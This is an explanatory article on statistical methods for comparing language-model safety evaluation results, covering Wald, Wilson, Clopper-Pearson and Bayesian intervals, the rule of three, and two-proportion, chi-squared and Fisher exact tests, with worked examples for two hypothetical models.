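# Statistical tests for comparing language-model safety results: Wilson intervals, McNemar's test, Cochran's Q and bootstrap effect sizes

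## What does a test of two safety results test?

In a safety evaluation, researchers send a language model a set of prompts, many of them requests for harmful help, and record its responses. Many evaluations reduce each response to one of two outcomes, such as refused or complied, or safe or unsafe. The headline result is the share of prompts with the bad outcome, which readers compare between models or between two versions of one model. A statistical test helps researchers judge whether the gap between two shares is larger than chance would readily produce, and much of the difficulty is in defining chance.

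### From responses to a rate

A judge has to label each response before the unsafe ones can be counted. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or a second language model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with a written rule that scores a response 1 if it gives substantive help with the harmful request and 0 if it does not. With one response per prompt, the unsafe rate is the number of ones divided by the number of prompts. When a model answers each prompt several times, the paper averages the scores within each prompt and then across prompts.

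Even this simple scheme requires choices. Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and the reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when the answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore report one rate for the final answer alone and another that counts a violation in either part. They do not count a missing final answer as a refusal. The rate depends on the judge, the prompts and the model's generation settings, so "12% unsafe" describes a model under one protocol. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurement. No statistical test can fix these problems afterwards, and an ordinary test does not account for the judge's labelling errors.

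Suppose researchers send 100 harmful prompts to model A and 100 to model B, and take one response to each. A gives 12 unsafe responses and B gives 24, so the unsafe rates are 12% and 24%, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the prompts are attacks, written to get past a model's safeguards, researchers usually call the unsafe rate the attack success rate. The refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer, is a separate measure, because a model can respond safely without refusing.

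### The prompts as a sample

A researcher can see from the counts that B gave more unsafe responses than A, and uses a test to judge whether that difference would extend to prompts that nobody sent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly assumes that the questions in an evaluation were drawn at random from a vast, unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The researcher wants to know the model's average score over that population but has only its score on the sample.

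Two kinds of luck then separate the sample from the population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise, which comes from drawing these prompts and not some equally good others, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same prompt. The two add up:

variance of the measured rate = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) ÷ number of prompts

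When each prompt gets one response, scored zero or one, the bracket equals p(1 − p), where p is the unsafe rate. For model A, that is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 3.2 percentage points.

How that variance splits matters to someone who cares only about these 100 prompts. If 12 of them always draw an unsafe response from A and the other 88 never do, every rerun gives exactly 12%, with no uncertainty. If each prompt instead has a 12% chance of drawing an unsafe response, reruns on the same prompts scatter around 12% with the full standard error of 3.2 points. A single run with 12 unsafe responses fits both cases equally well, so the researchers would have to send each prompt several times to tell them apart. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark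 binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives an example of the first case for a benchmark (a fixed published set of test problems), in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its score has no sampling noise, yet the usual formula gives it the largest variance a proportion can have.

A comparison of A and B on these 100 prompts alone needs to account only for prediction noise. If both models always gave the same response to the same prompt, there would be no uncertainty in the 12-point gap.

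Researchers disagree about how often that narrower question is the right one. Wang thinks it seldom is, and gives as exceptions a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. Ye considers it appropriate for comparing two models on the same published benchmark. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also treat the benchmark as the entire population, and estimate a model's score on all of it from a subset of the questions. The choice can change the result. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second.

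For safety work, the wider population of prompts is usually the better target, because people use safety results to learn how a model will respond to prompts it hasn't seen yet. But a developer who wants to know whether an update fixed 100 known failures has good reason to limit the conclusion to those 100.

Nobody draws safety prompts at random from what users will send, which weakens any inference from a benchmark to a wider population of prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, find that common sets of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 items, that some papers use as few as 40, and that the prompts tend to be short, repetitive and in English. In their example of 75 successful attacks in 150 attempts, the interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and they expect the uncertainty about real-world robustness to be much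 larger. A p-value is therefore best read as applying to prompts of the kind the benchmark's makers write, and extending the result to actual users needs a separate argument.

### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose for now that A and B each received their own 100 prompts, drawn separately from one population. The *null hypothesis* is that the two models have the same unsafe rate over the whole population. If this is true, the 12-point gap is due to chance in which prompts each model received and how it answered them.

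The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.027 here, so if A and B were equally safe and the other assumptions held, fewer than 3 in 100 such experiments would show a gap of 12 points or more. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize that the p-value depends on all of these assumptions. A small p-value indicates that the data fit poorly with the assumptions as a whole, but not which one is wrong. The unsafe rates may differ, but it is also possible that B's responses went to a stricter judge, or that the researchers ran five comparisons and published the one that looked best.

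Researchers commonly call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less. A *false positive* occurs when they declare a difference although the null hypothesis is true. At this cut-off, a team that compared many pairs of equally safe models would wrongly declare a difference in about 5 comparisons out of 100. Current practice mixes two rival traditions, which Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. Ronald Fisher read the p-value as a measure of the evidence in the case at hand, whereas Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a cut-off, fixed in advance, that would limit errors over many uses.

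*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. If the true unsafe rates were 12% and 24%, an experiment with 100 separate prompts per model would find a significant difference only about 60% of the time, even though one rate is double the other.

A *confidence interval* gives the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. Greenland and colleagues construct it by testing every possible value for the true gap and keeping those that the test would not reject at 0.05. The Wilson interval applies the same idea to a single rate. For A and B, a common approximation gives an interval for the gap of roughly 1.5 to 22.5 percentage points, so B might be barely worse than A or much worse. *Coverage* is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated sampling. If many teams drew fresh prompts and each computed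 a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true gap. The 95% describes the method, since any one interval, such as 1.5 to 22.5, either contains the true gap or does not.

### What a p-value is not

The most common mistake is to read a p-value of 0.027 as a 2.7% chance that A and B are equally safe, or that luck alone produced the gap. The calculation assumes that A and B are equally safe, so it cannot also give the probability that they are.

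Even well-trained people make this mistake. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group. In one study, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability. Confidence intervals help somewhat. Among Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as an interval.

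A p-value does not measure the size of a difference. With enough prompts, a gap of half a point between two models can produce a tiny p-value. A p-value is also a poor guide to what a repeat of the experiment would show. Greenland and colleagues point out that if the true effect equaled the observed one, a second experiment of the same design would have an even chance of giving a larger p-value.

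Treating a large p-value as proof of no difference is probably the misreading with the worst consequences for safety. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen3 models, a family of openly available language models, with written-out reasoning switched on and off. On prompts with a recorded answer in both modes, reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. The increases were statistically significant for the three smaller models but not for the largest. This doesn't show that reasoning leaves the largest model's safety unchanged, because its unsafe rate still rose in the sample and a test can easily miss a small effect.

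### Three questions that decide the method

The 0.027 figure relied on each model having its own prompts. The same totals from a different design need a different calculation. Before choosing a test, researchers need to know whether the conditions (models, or one model under particular settings) share prompts, how many conditions they are comparing, and whether the responses within a condition are independent. A table with one row per prompt and one column per model shows the answers.

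**Do the conditions share prompts?** If they do not, each row has an entry for only one model:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 1 | |
| … | … | |
| 101 | | 0 |
| 102 | | 1 |
| … | | … |
| Unsafe responses | 12 | 24 |

In a paired design both models receive the same 100 prompts, and every row is full:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
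| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| … | … | … |
| Unsafe responses | 12 | 24 |

The bottom lines of the two tables agree, but the second table holds more information. All 12 of A's failures might fall on prompts where B also failed, or none of them might. A paired test uses the rows where the models disagree (the discordant pairs). Wang compares the two designs to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated gap whenever two models tend to do badly on the same questions, which he expects even of unrelated models.

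**How many conditions are there?** A third model adds a column:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), a study of position bias in ten models, uses McNemar's test for two conditions on the same items and Cochran's Q for more than two. Adding conditions also creates more pairs to compare, and so more chances of a false positive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gave ten models the same 1,445 prompts, which allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten models were equally good, testing each pair at 0.05 would produce about two false positives on average.

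**Are the responses within a condition independent?** Here the trouble lies in the rows. Suppose that the 100 prompts are really 50 requests, each in two languages:

| Request | Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | French | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | English | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | French | 0 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |

If a model always treats both versions of a request alike, the researchers have 50 independent observations, not 100, and a test that assumes 100 independent observations will overstate the evidence. Such groups of related observations, called clusters, are common. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark whose tasks all come from 12 software repositories.

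One study can need more than one test. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for toxic output, uses McNemar's test when changing the task gives two outcomes for the same item, and a regression adjusted for clustering to compare subject areas.

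## How uncertain is a single refusal or failure rate?

Before anyone compares model A's 12 unsafe responses in 100 with model B's 24, each rate needs its own confidence interval. The several formulas for calculating one give nearly the same interval for model A, but very different intervals for a model with no unsafe responses, which is the result a safety team most hopes to see. All of the formulas assume that the 100 responses are independent and that each has the same chance of being unsafe. The count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin.

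### The textbook interval

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n )

p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Model A's standard error of 3.2 points gives an interval from 5.6% to 18.4%. Model B's interval runs from 15.6% to 32.4%.

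Now suppose that a model gives no unsafe response to the 100 prompts. The observed rate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly rules out any failure rate above 0, since a model that fails on 1% of prompts would still get through 100 of them without a failure about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Similarly, if a model refuses all 100 prompts, the interval for its refusal rate runs from 100% to 100%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, have the same problem, because resampling 100 zeros produces only zeros.

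The Wald interval also misbehaves close to zero. With 1, 2 or 3 unsafe responses in 100, its lower limit is negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating the average of many independent results as roughly normal.)

The Wald interval can also be unreliable for less extreme results and larger samples, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. They calculated the exact coverage of the nominal 95% interval for many combinations of true rate and sample size, and found that it varies erratically. With 100 prompts, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage jumps because counts are whole numbers. The Wald interval for 6 unsafe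 responses ends at 10.65%, so it contains the lower rate but not the higher one. A count of 6 occurs about 4% of the time, which accounts for the drop.

More data can even make the interval less reliable. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592 because the interval computed from a single failure no longer reaches 0.5%. A developer who tested a model with that failure rate on 592 prompts would have about a one-in-five chance of publishing an interval that excludes the true rate.

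The rule textbooks usually give for when to use the Wald interval doesn't help much. It requires the expected numbers of successes and failures to both be at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but coverage is still only 91.9%. The true rate is also unknown, so nobody can check whether the condition holds.

### Deriving the Wilson interval

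The Wald interval is inaccurate because it uses the standard error at the observed rate for every possible true rate, even though the standard error depends on the true rate. If model A's true rate were 6%, the standard error for 100 prompts would be 2.4 points, and the observed 12% would be 2.5 standard errors away, too far to be plausible at the 95% level. If the true rate were 19%, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and 12% would be only 1.8 standard errors away. A 95% interval should therefore exclude 6% and include 19%. The Wald interval does the opposite because it uses 3.2 points throughout.

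A score test computes the standard error from the hypothesised rate. The Wilson interval consists of every rate that this test would not reject. Brown and colleagues trace the interval to Wilson's *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (1927), which derives it by solving a quadratic equation.

The derivation starts from the condition for keeping a candidate rate p, which is that the observed rate lies within z standard errors of it:

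|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

Squaring both sides removes the root:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in p gives a quadratic:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

The rates that satisfy this lie between the two roots, which the usual formula for quadratics supplies:

p = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z² is 3.84. With no unsafe responses in 100, the last term of the quadratic is zero, leaving 103.84p² − 3.84p ≤ 0. Its roots are 0 and 3.84 ÷ 103.84, so the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. For model A the quadratic is 103.84p² − 27.84p + 1.44 ≤ 0, with roots at 7.0% and 19.8%. For model B it is 103.84p² − 51.84p + 5.76 ≤ 0, with roots at 16.7% and 33.2%. The intervals for A and B overlap slightly, but testing the difference directly is a better way to compare the models than checking for overlap.

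The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (x + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84), where x is the number of unsafe responses. This is the unsafe rate after adding about four imaginary prompts, half of them with unsafe responses. For model A, the observed rate is 12% and the midpoint is 13.4%. Moving the midpoint towards 50% keeps the interval from having zero width when no responses are unsafe, and this shift shrinks as n grows.

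Alan Agresti and Brent Coull turned this into a shortcut that adds two successes and two failures to the data, then applies the Wald formula. Brown and colleagues recommend a version of the shortcut for samples above 40, because it is simple and performs about as well as Wilson at those sizes. In a comment published with Brown and colleagues' paper, Agresti and Coull preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice and their own for teaching beginners. Software computes either one instantly, so there is little reason to use the shortcut in a safety evaluation.

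### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval still relies on a normal approximation. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, so many authors call it "exact". Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the true rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would occur 2.5% of the time. For model A, which gave 12 unsafe responses, the interval is 6.4% to 20.0%.

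The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95%, whatever the true rate. The drawback is that coverage usually exceeds 95%, because whole-number counts seldom allow an error of exactly 2.5% on each side. Beyer and colleagues reported an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes in 150 attempts, which matches a Clopper-Pearson calculation. The Wilson interval would be slightly narrower, at 42.1% to 57.9%.

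A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the researcher believed about the rate before seeing the data, and updates it. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, then after x unsafe responses to n prompts the updated distribution (the posterior) is a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

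The central 95% of this distribution is called a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. For model A, the posterior is Beta(13, 89) and the credible interval is 7.0% to 19.8%, which matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

| Method | 0 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
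| Wald | 0 to 0% | 5.6 to 18.4% | 15.6 to 32.4% |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.7% | 7.0 to 19.8% | 16.7 to 33.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 3.6% | 6.4 to 20.0% | 16.0 to 33.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.03 to 3.6% | 7.0 to 19.8% | 16.7 to 33.3% |

The choice of prior matters most when failures are few. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is a common alternative to the uniform prior and puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For 0 failures in 100, it gives an upper limit of 2.5%, compared with 3.6% from the uniform prior. Brown and colleagues rate the Jeffreys interval highly but consider its upper limit too small when the count is zero, and replace it with the Clopper-Pearson limit. A developer could defend a prior that favours low rates by pointing to the model's safety training, but critics could fairly object that the conclusion then rests partly on what the developer already believed.

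### What zero failures can rule out

When the count is zero, the only open question is how high the true rate could be, and a short calculation answers it. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 2.95% for 100 prompts. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the answer is close to 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three: after n prompts with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. A thousand prompts without a failure would put the limit at about 0.3%.

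The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.0% for 100 prompts, while Wilson gives 3.7% and Clopper-Pearson 3.6%. Most of the gap arises because the rule of three is a one-sided limit, with the full 5% chance of error on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher.

| Method | How it treats 0 of 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | standard error of zero | 0% |
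| Jeffreys posterior, unmodified | 97.5% point of Beta(½, 100½) | 2.5% |
| Exact one-sided limit | 1 − 0.05^(1/100) | 2.95% |
| Rule of three | 3 ÷ 100 | 3.0% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 1 − 0.025^(1/101) | 3.59% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1 − 0.025^(1/100) | 3.62% |
| Wilson | 3.84 ÷ 103.84 | 3.70% |

Apart from Wald's, these limits all fall between 2.5% and 3.7%, so 100 prompts aren't enough to establish a failure rate below 1%. The choice of method can still change a decision. Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if the 95% upper limit on its unsafe rate is below 3%. A model with no failures in 100 prompts would pass under the exact one-sided limit and fail under Wilson, so the developer should name the method before running the test.

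### A simulation with language-model evaluations in mind

Bowyer and colleagues compared these intervals on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true rate and could therefore measure coverage. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 simulated evaluations. They repeated the whole exercise five times with different random seeds. They computed each type of interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

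The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior stayed close to the stated coverage at all four sample sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that Wald intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Wald intervals can have poor coverage without being too short, which is the usual cause, because they are centred in the wrong place. Model B's Wald interval is slightly wider than its Wilson interval (16.7 points against 16.5) but sits about a point lower.

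In their title, Bowyer and colleagues warn against using these methods with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". They deliberately set no exact threshold, because the number of questions needed depends on the evaluation. They also argue that a threshold is unnecessary, because Wilson and Beta intervals are just as easy to compute and perform no worse on large samples.

The 92.5% figure may not carry over to safety work, because it is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and only about one in twenty of those would be below 5%. Benchmark accuracy might plausibly fall anywhere in that range, but the unsafe rate of a well-defended model is often close to zero, where the Wald interval performs worst. If the true rate is 1%, a nominal 95% Wald interval from 100 prompts has coverage of about 63%, mainly because the interval has zero width when there are no failures. Bowyer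 and colleagues also reran their simulations with models they expected to do very well or very badly, and found that Bayesian intervals generally covered at least as well as Wald intervals. But this result is still an average over a range of rates, and coverage at the rate of a developer's particular model may differ.

### The Wilson interval when failures are rare

The Wilson interval has a weak spot of its own at very low rates. The exact coverage for 100 prompts follows from binomial probabilities:

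| True unsafe rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.176% | 16.2% | 83.8% | 98.6% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 91.0% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| 2% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Coverage is lowest at a true rate of 0.176% because the Wilson interval for 1 unsafe response in 100 starts at 0.177%, just above the true rate, and intervals for higher counts start higher still. Only a count of zero gives an interval that contains the true rate, and a model with this rate produces no unsafe responses in 100 prompts 83.8% of the time. If the true rate were slightly above 0.177%, the interval for a count of 1 would also contain it, and coverage would jump to nearly 99%.

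Larger samples don't remove the dip. Brown and colleagues show that it occurs at a true rate of about 0.1765 ÷ n, where coverage approaches 83.8% as n grows. With 1,000 prompts, the dip is at a true rate of about 0.018%. When the expected number of failures is at least one, the lowest coverage for large samples is about 92%, compared with 86% for the Wald interval.

When the true failure rate is 0.176%, the interval misses it in 16.2% of tests instead of the intended 5%. Every miss overstates the risk, because it happens when a very safe model has an unlucky test and the whole interval lies above the true rate. Most of the misses are tiny. Tests with exactly one failure account for 14.8 of the 16.2 percentage points, and their intervals start less than 0.001 percentage points above the true rate. Most of the rest come from tests with two failures, where the interval starts at 0.55%, about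 three times the true rate.

An interval wholly below the true rate is more dangerous, because it makes a model look safer than it is. With 100 prompts, the Wilson interval cannot make this error if the true rate is below 3.7%, because its upper limit is at least that high even with no failures. If the true rate is just above 3.7%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 prompts is about 2.3%, which is within the 2.5% that a two-sided interval allows on each side. With one or two failures, the upper limits are 5.4% and 7.0%, the same as Clopper-Pearson to one decimal place. A team that mainly wants to know how high the unsafe rate could be therefore loses very little by using Wilson.

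The Beta interval with a uniform prior performs worse than Wilson in this region. Its coverage falls to about 79% at a true rate of 0.24%. For 0 of 100, its lower limit is 0.025%, so the interval excludes the zero rate of a perfectly safe model, and its coverage is close to zero for true rates below that limit. These errors also overstate the risk. The remedy is to set the lower limit to zero whenever the count is zero, as Brown and colleagues do for the Jeffreys interval.

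A modified Wilson interval replaces the lower limit when the number of failures is very small. For 1, 2 and 3 failures in 100, the new lower limits are 0.051%, 0.355% and 0.818%. The upper limits do not change. The modification removes the deepest dips in coverage, but few people will find it in their software.

### When a guarantee is worth the extra width

Statisticians disagree about whether average coverage near 95% is good enough. Brown and colleagues think it is, and call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless someone strictly requires coverage of at least 95%. George Casella, in a comment published with their paper, was uncomfortable presenting an interval whose coverage falls short of its stated confidence: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta, in another comment, rejected the idea that too much coverage is as bad as too little.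 They also pointed out that the Blyth-Still-Casella interval guarantees at least 95% coverage and is less conservative than Clopper-Pearson. In their comparison at 25 trials, it was shorter on average than the Wilson interval for true rates below 10% or above 90%.

Wilson is the sensible default for an ordinary results table. Clopper-Pearson is better when an outside party will hold a developer to the stated 95%, as in a contract or a regulatory threshold, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. At this sample size, it widens model A's interval only modestly, from 12.8 to 13.7 percentage points.

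Clopper-Pearson is also safer when a claim depends on the lower limit. Suppose researchers see one unsafe response in 100 and want to claim that the model's unsafe rate is above 0.1%. The Wilson interval starts at 0.177%, which appears to support the claim, but the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 0.025%, which does not. Clopper-Pearson gives the sounder answer here because a model with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would produce at least one unsafe response in about 10% of such tests.

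If researchers only need to know whether the unsafe rate could exceed some level, a one-sided upper limit is more direct than a two-sided interval, and it is lower than the interval's upper end at the same confidence level. They have to choose it before seeing the results, because reporting an upper limit after a good result and a lower limit after a bad one, each with a 5% chance of error, could raise the overall chance of error to 10%.

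Researchers should also use the exact Clopper-Pearson method for the one-sided limit. Brown and colleagues caution that the skew of the binomial distribution affects one-sided intervals more than two-sided ones, because errors on the two sides can no longer offset each other. For 0 failures in 100 tries, the Wilson formula with the one-sided value 1.645 in place of 1.96 gives an upper limit of 2.6%, below the exact 2.95%. A model with a true unsafe rate of 2.7% would produce no failures in 6.5% of such tests, and the reported Wilson limit would then be too low.

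## How do two-proportion, chi-squared and exact tests differ?

Models A and B each answered their own random sample of 100 prompts, so the two samples were independent. A test for independent samples gave a p-value of 0.027 for the difference between A's 12 unsafe responses and B's 24. A company could also get independent samples by randomly splitting incoming requests between two versions of a model.

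*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) reviewed decades of work on comparing two independent rates and found no consensus method. For A and B, the usual methods give p-values between 0.025 and 0.043. All of these are below 0.05, but only some of them would be if B had given one fewer unsafe response.

### The z-test and Pearson's chi-squared test

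The two-proportion z-test divides the observed gap by its standard error under the null hypothesis. If A and B share one unsafe rate, the best estimate of it is the pooled rate p̄, which is 36 unsafe responses in 200, or 18%. The statistic is

z = (p̂B − p̂A) ÷ √( p̄(1 − p̄)(1/nA + 1/nB) )

The standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82 × 0.02), or 5.43 percentage points. The 12-point gap is 2.21 standard errors, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.027 under a normal distribution.

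Pearson's chi-squared test starts from a table of counts and compares each with the count expected if both models had the pooled rate. The expected counts are in brackets:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 (18) | 88 (82) | 100 |
| Model B | 24 (18) | 76 (82) | 100 |

Each cell contributes (observed − expected)² ÷ expected. The two unsafe cells contribute 36 ÷ 18 = 2 each and the two safe cells 36 ÷ 82 = 0.44 each, for a total of 4.88. The p-value is again 0.027.

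The agreement is exact, because the chi-squared statistic for two groups is the square of z. To see why, take one model with x unsafe responses to n prompts. Its safe count misses the expected value by the same amount as its unsafe count, in the opposite direction, so its two cells together contribute

(x − np̄)² × [ 1/(np̄) + 1/(n(1 − p̄)) ] = n(p̂ − p̄)² ÷ ( p̄(1 − p̄) )

Now write d for the gap p̂B − p̂A. Since p̄ is the average of the two rates weighted by sample size, p̂A lies d × nB/(nA + nB) below it and p̂B lies d × nA/(nA + nB) above it. Putting these distances into the expression and adding the two models gives

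χ² = d² × [ nAnB/(nA + nB) ] ÷ ( p̄(1 − p̄) ) = d² ÷ [ p̄(1 − p̄)(1/nA + 1/nB) ] = z²

The p-values match as well, because the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom is by definition the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Likewise, the familiar chi-squared cut-off of 3.84 is the square of the normal cut-off, 1.96.

Reporting both tests therefore adds nothing, but each has uses the other lacks. Squaring removes the sign of z, so the chi-squared statistic is the same whether B is worse than A or better. Because z keeps its sign, a developer who decided before the experiment that only an increase in the unsafe rate mattered could use a one-sided p-value, here 0.014. The z-test also leads naturally to an interval for the difference between the two rates.

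The chi-squared test extends to more than two models. With k models and two outcomes, it has k − 1 degrees of freedom, because the models' deviations from the pooled rate must balance out and the last one follows from the others. Suppose a third model had its own 100 prompts and gave 18 unsafe responses. The pooled rate would still be 18%, so the new model would add nothing to the statistic of 4.88, but with two degrees of freedom the p-value would be 0.087. This is an omnibus test of whether any of the three models differ, so including a third model with an intermediate rate can keep it from detecting a difference between the other two.

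### Pooled and unpooled standard errors

The pooled standard error assumes that the null hypothesis is true, which makes sense in a test of that hypothesis. An interval for the gap needs a standard error that allows the two rates to differ. The usual choice adds the two models' separate variances:

√( p̂A(1 − p̂A)/nA + p̂B(1 − p̂B)/nB )

This unpooled version is 5.37 points, and 12 ± 1.96 × 5.37 gives the earlier interval of 1.5 to 22.5 points. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions* (Peer and Azriel, 2023) calls this interval the Wald interval, which is also the name of its counterpart for a single rate.

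With equal sample sizes, the unpooled standard error is never larger than the pooled one, so a test that uses it gives a slightly smaller p-value (0.025 for A and B). A pooled test and an unpooled interval can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly. If two models each gave 100 responses, of which 2 and 8 were unsafe, the pooled test would give p = 0.052, while the unpooled 95% interval would run from 0.02 to 11.98 percentage points and just exclude zero. A paper that reports a p-value from one formula and an interval from the other should say so.

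### Yates's correction and Fisher's exact test

The z-test and the chi-squared test both use a smooth curve to approximate the distribution of whole-number counts. Frank Yates proposed a correction in 1934 that moves each observed count half a unit towards its expected value. For A and B, each difference between observed and expected counts falls from 6 to 5.5, the statistic falls from 4.88 to 4.10, and the p-value rises from 0.027 to about 0.043.

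Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value by counting possible arrangements of the results, rather than approximating it with a curve. It treats the total of 36 unsafe responses as fixed. If A and B were equally safe, those 36 would be scattered at random over the 200 prompts, and the hypergeometric distribution gives the chance that a particular number of them fall among A's 100. A split of 12 to 24, or a more uneven one in either direction, has a probability of 0.042. Yates's correction gives nearly the same answer because it approximates this calculation.

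Many statisticians call Fisher's test conservative, meaning that its false positive rate is usually below the stated 5%. With 36 unsafe responses in total, the possible p-values jump from 0.042 for a 12–24 split to 0.097 for 13–23. At the 0.05 level, the test therefore rejects only splits at least as uneven as 12–24, and its false positive rate is 4.2%. With 35 unsafe responses, a 12–23 split gives 0.062, so the test rejects only splits at least as uneven as 11–24, and the false positive rate drops to 2.5%. Fisher's test keeps the rate at or below 5% for every possible total, so the average rate is well below 5%.

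The z-test has no such limit for individual totals. It rejects a 12–23 split, which means that its false positive rate is 6.2% when the total happens to be 35, but for other totals the rate is below 5%. One response fewer from B is enough to separate the methods:

| Method | 12 against 24 | 12 against 23 |
|---|---|---|
| z-test, unpooled | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| z-test, pooled (same as chi-squared) | 0.027 | 0.041 |
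| Fisher, mid-p | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| Fisher | 0.042 | 0.062 |
| Chi-squared with Yates's correction | 0.043 | 0.063 |

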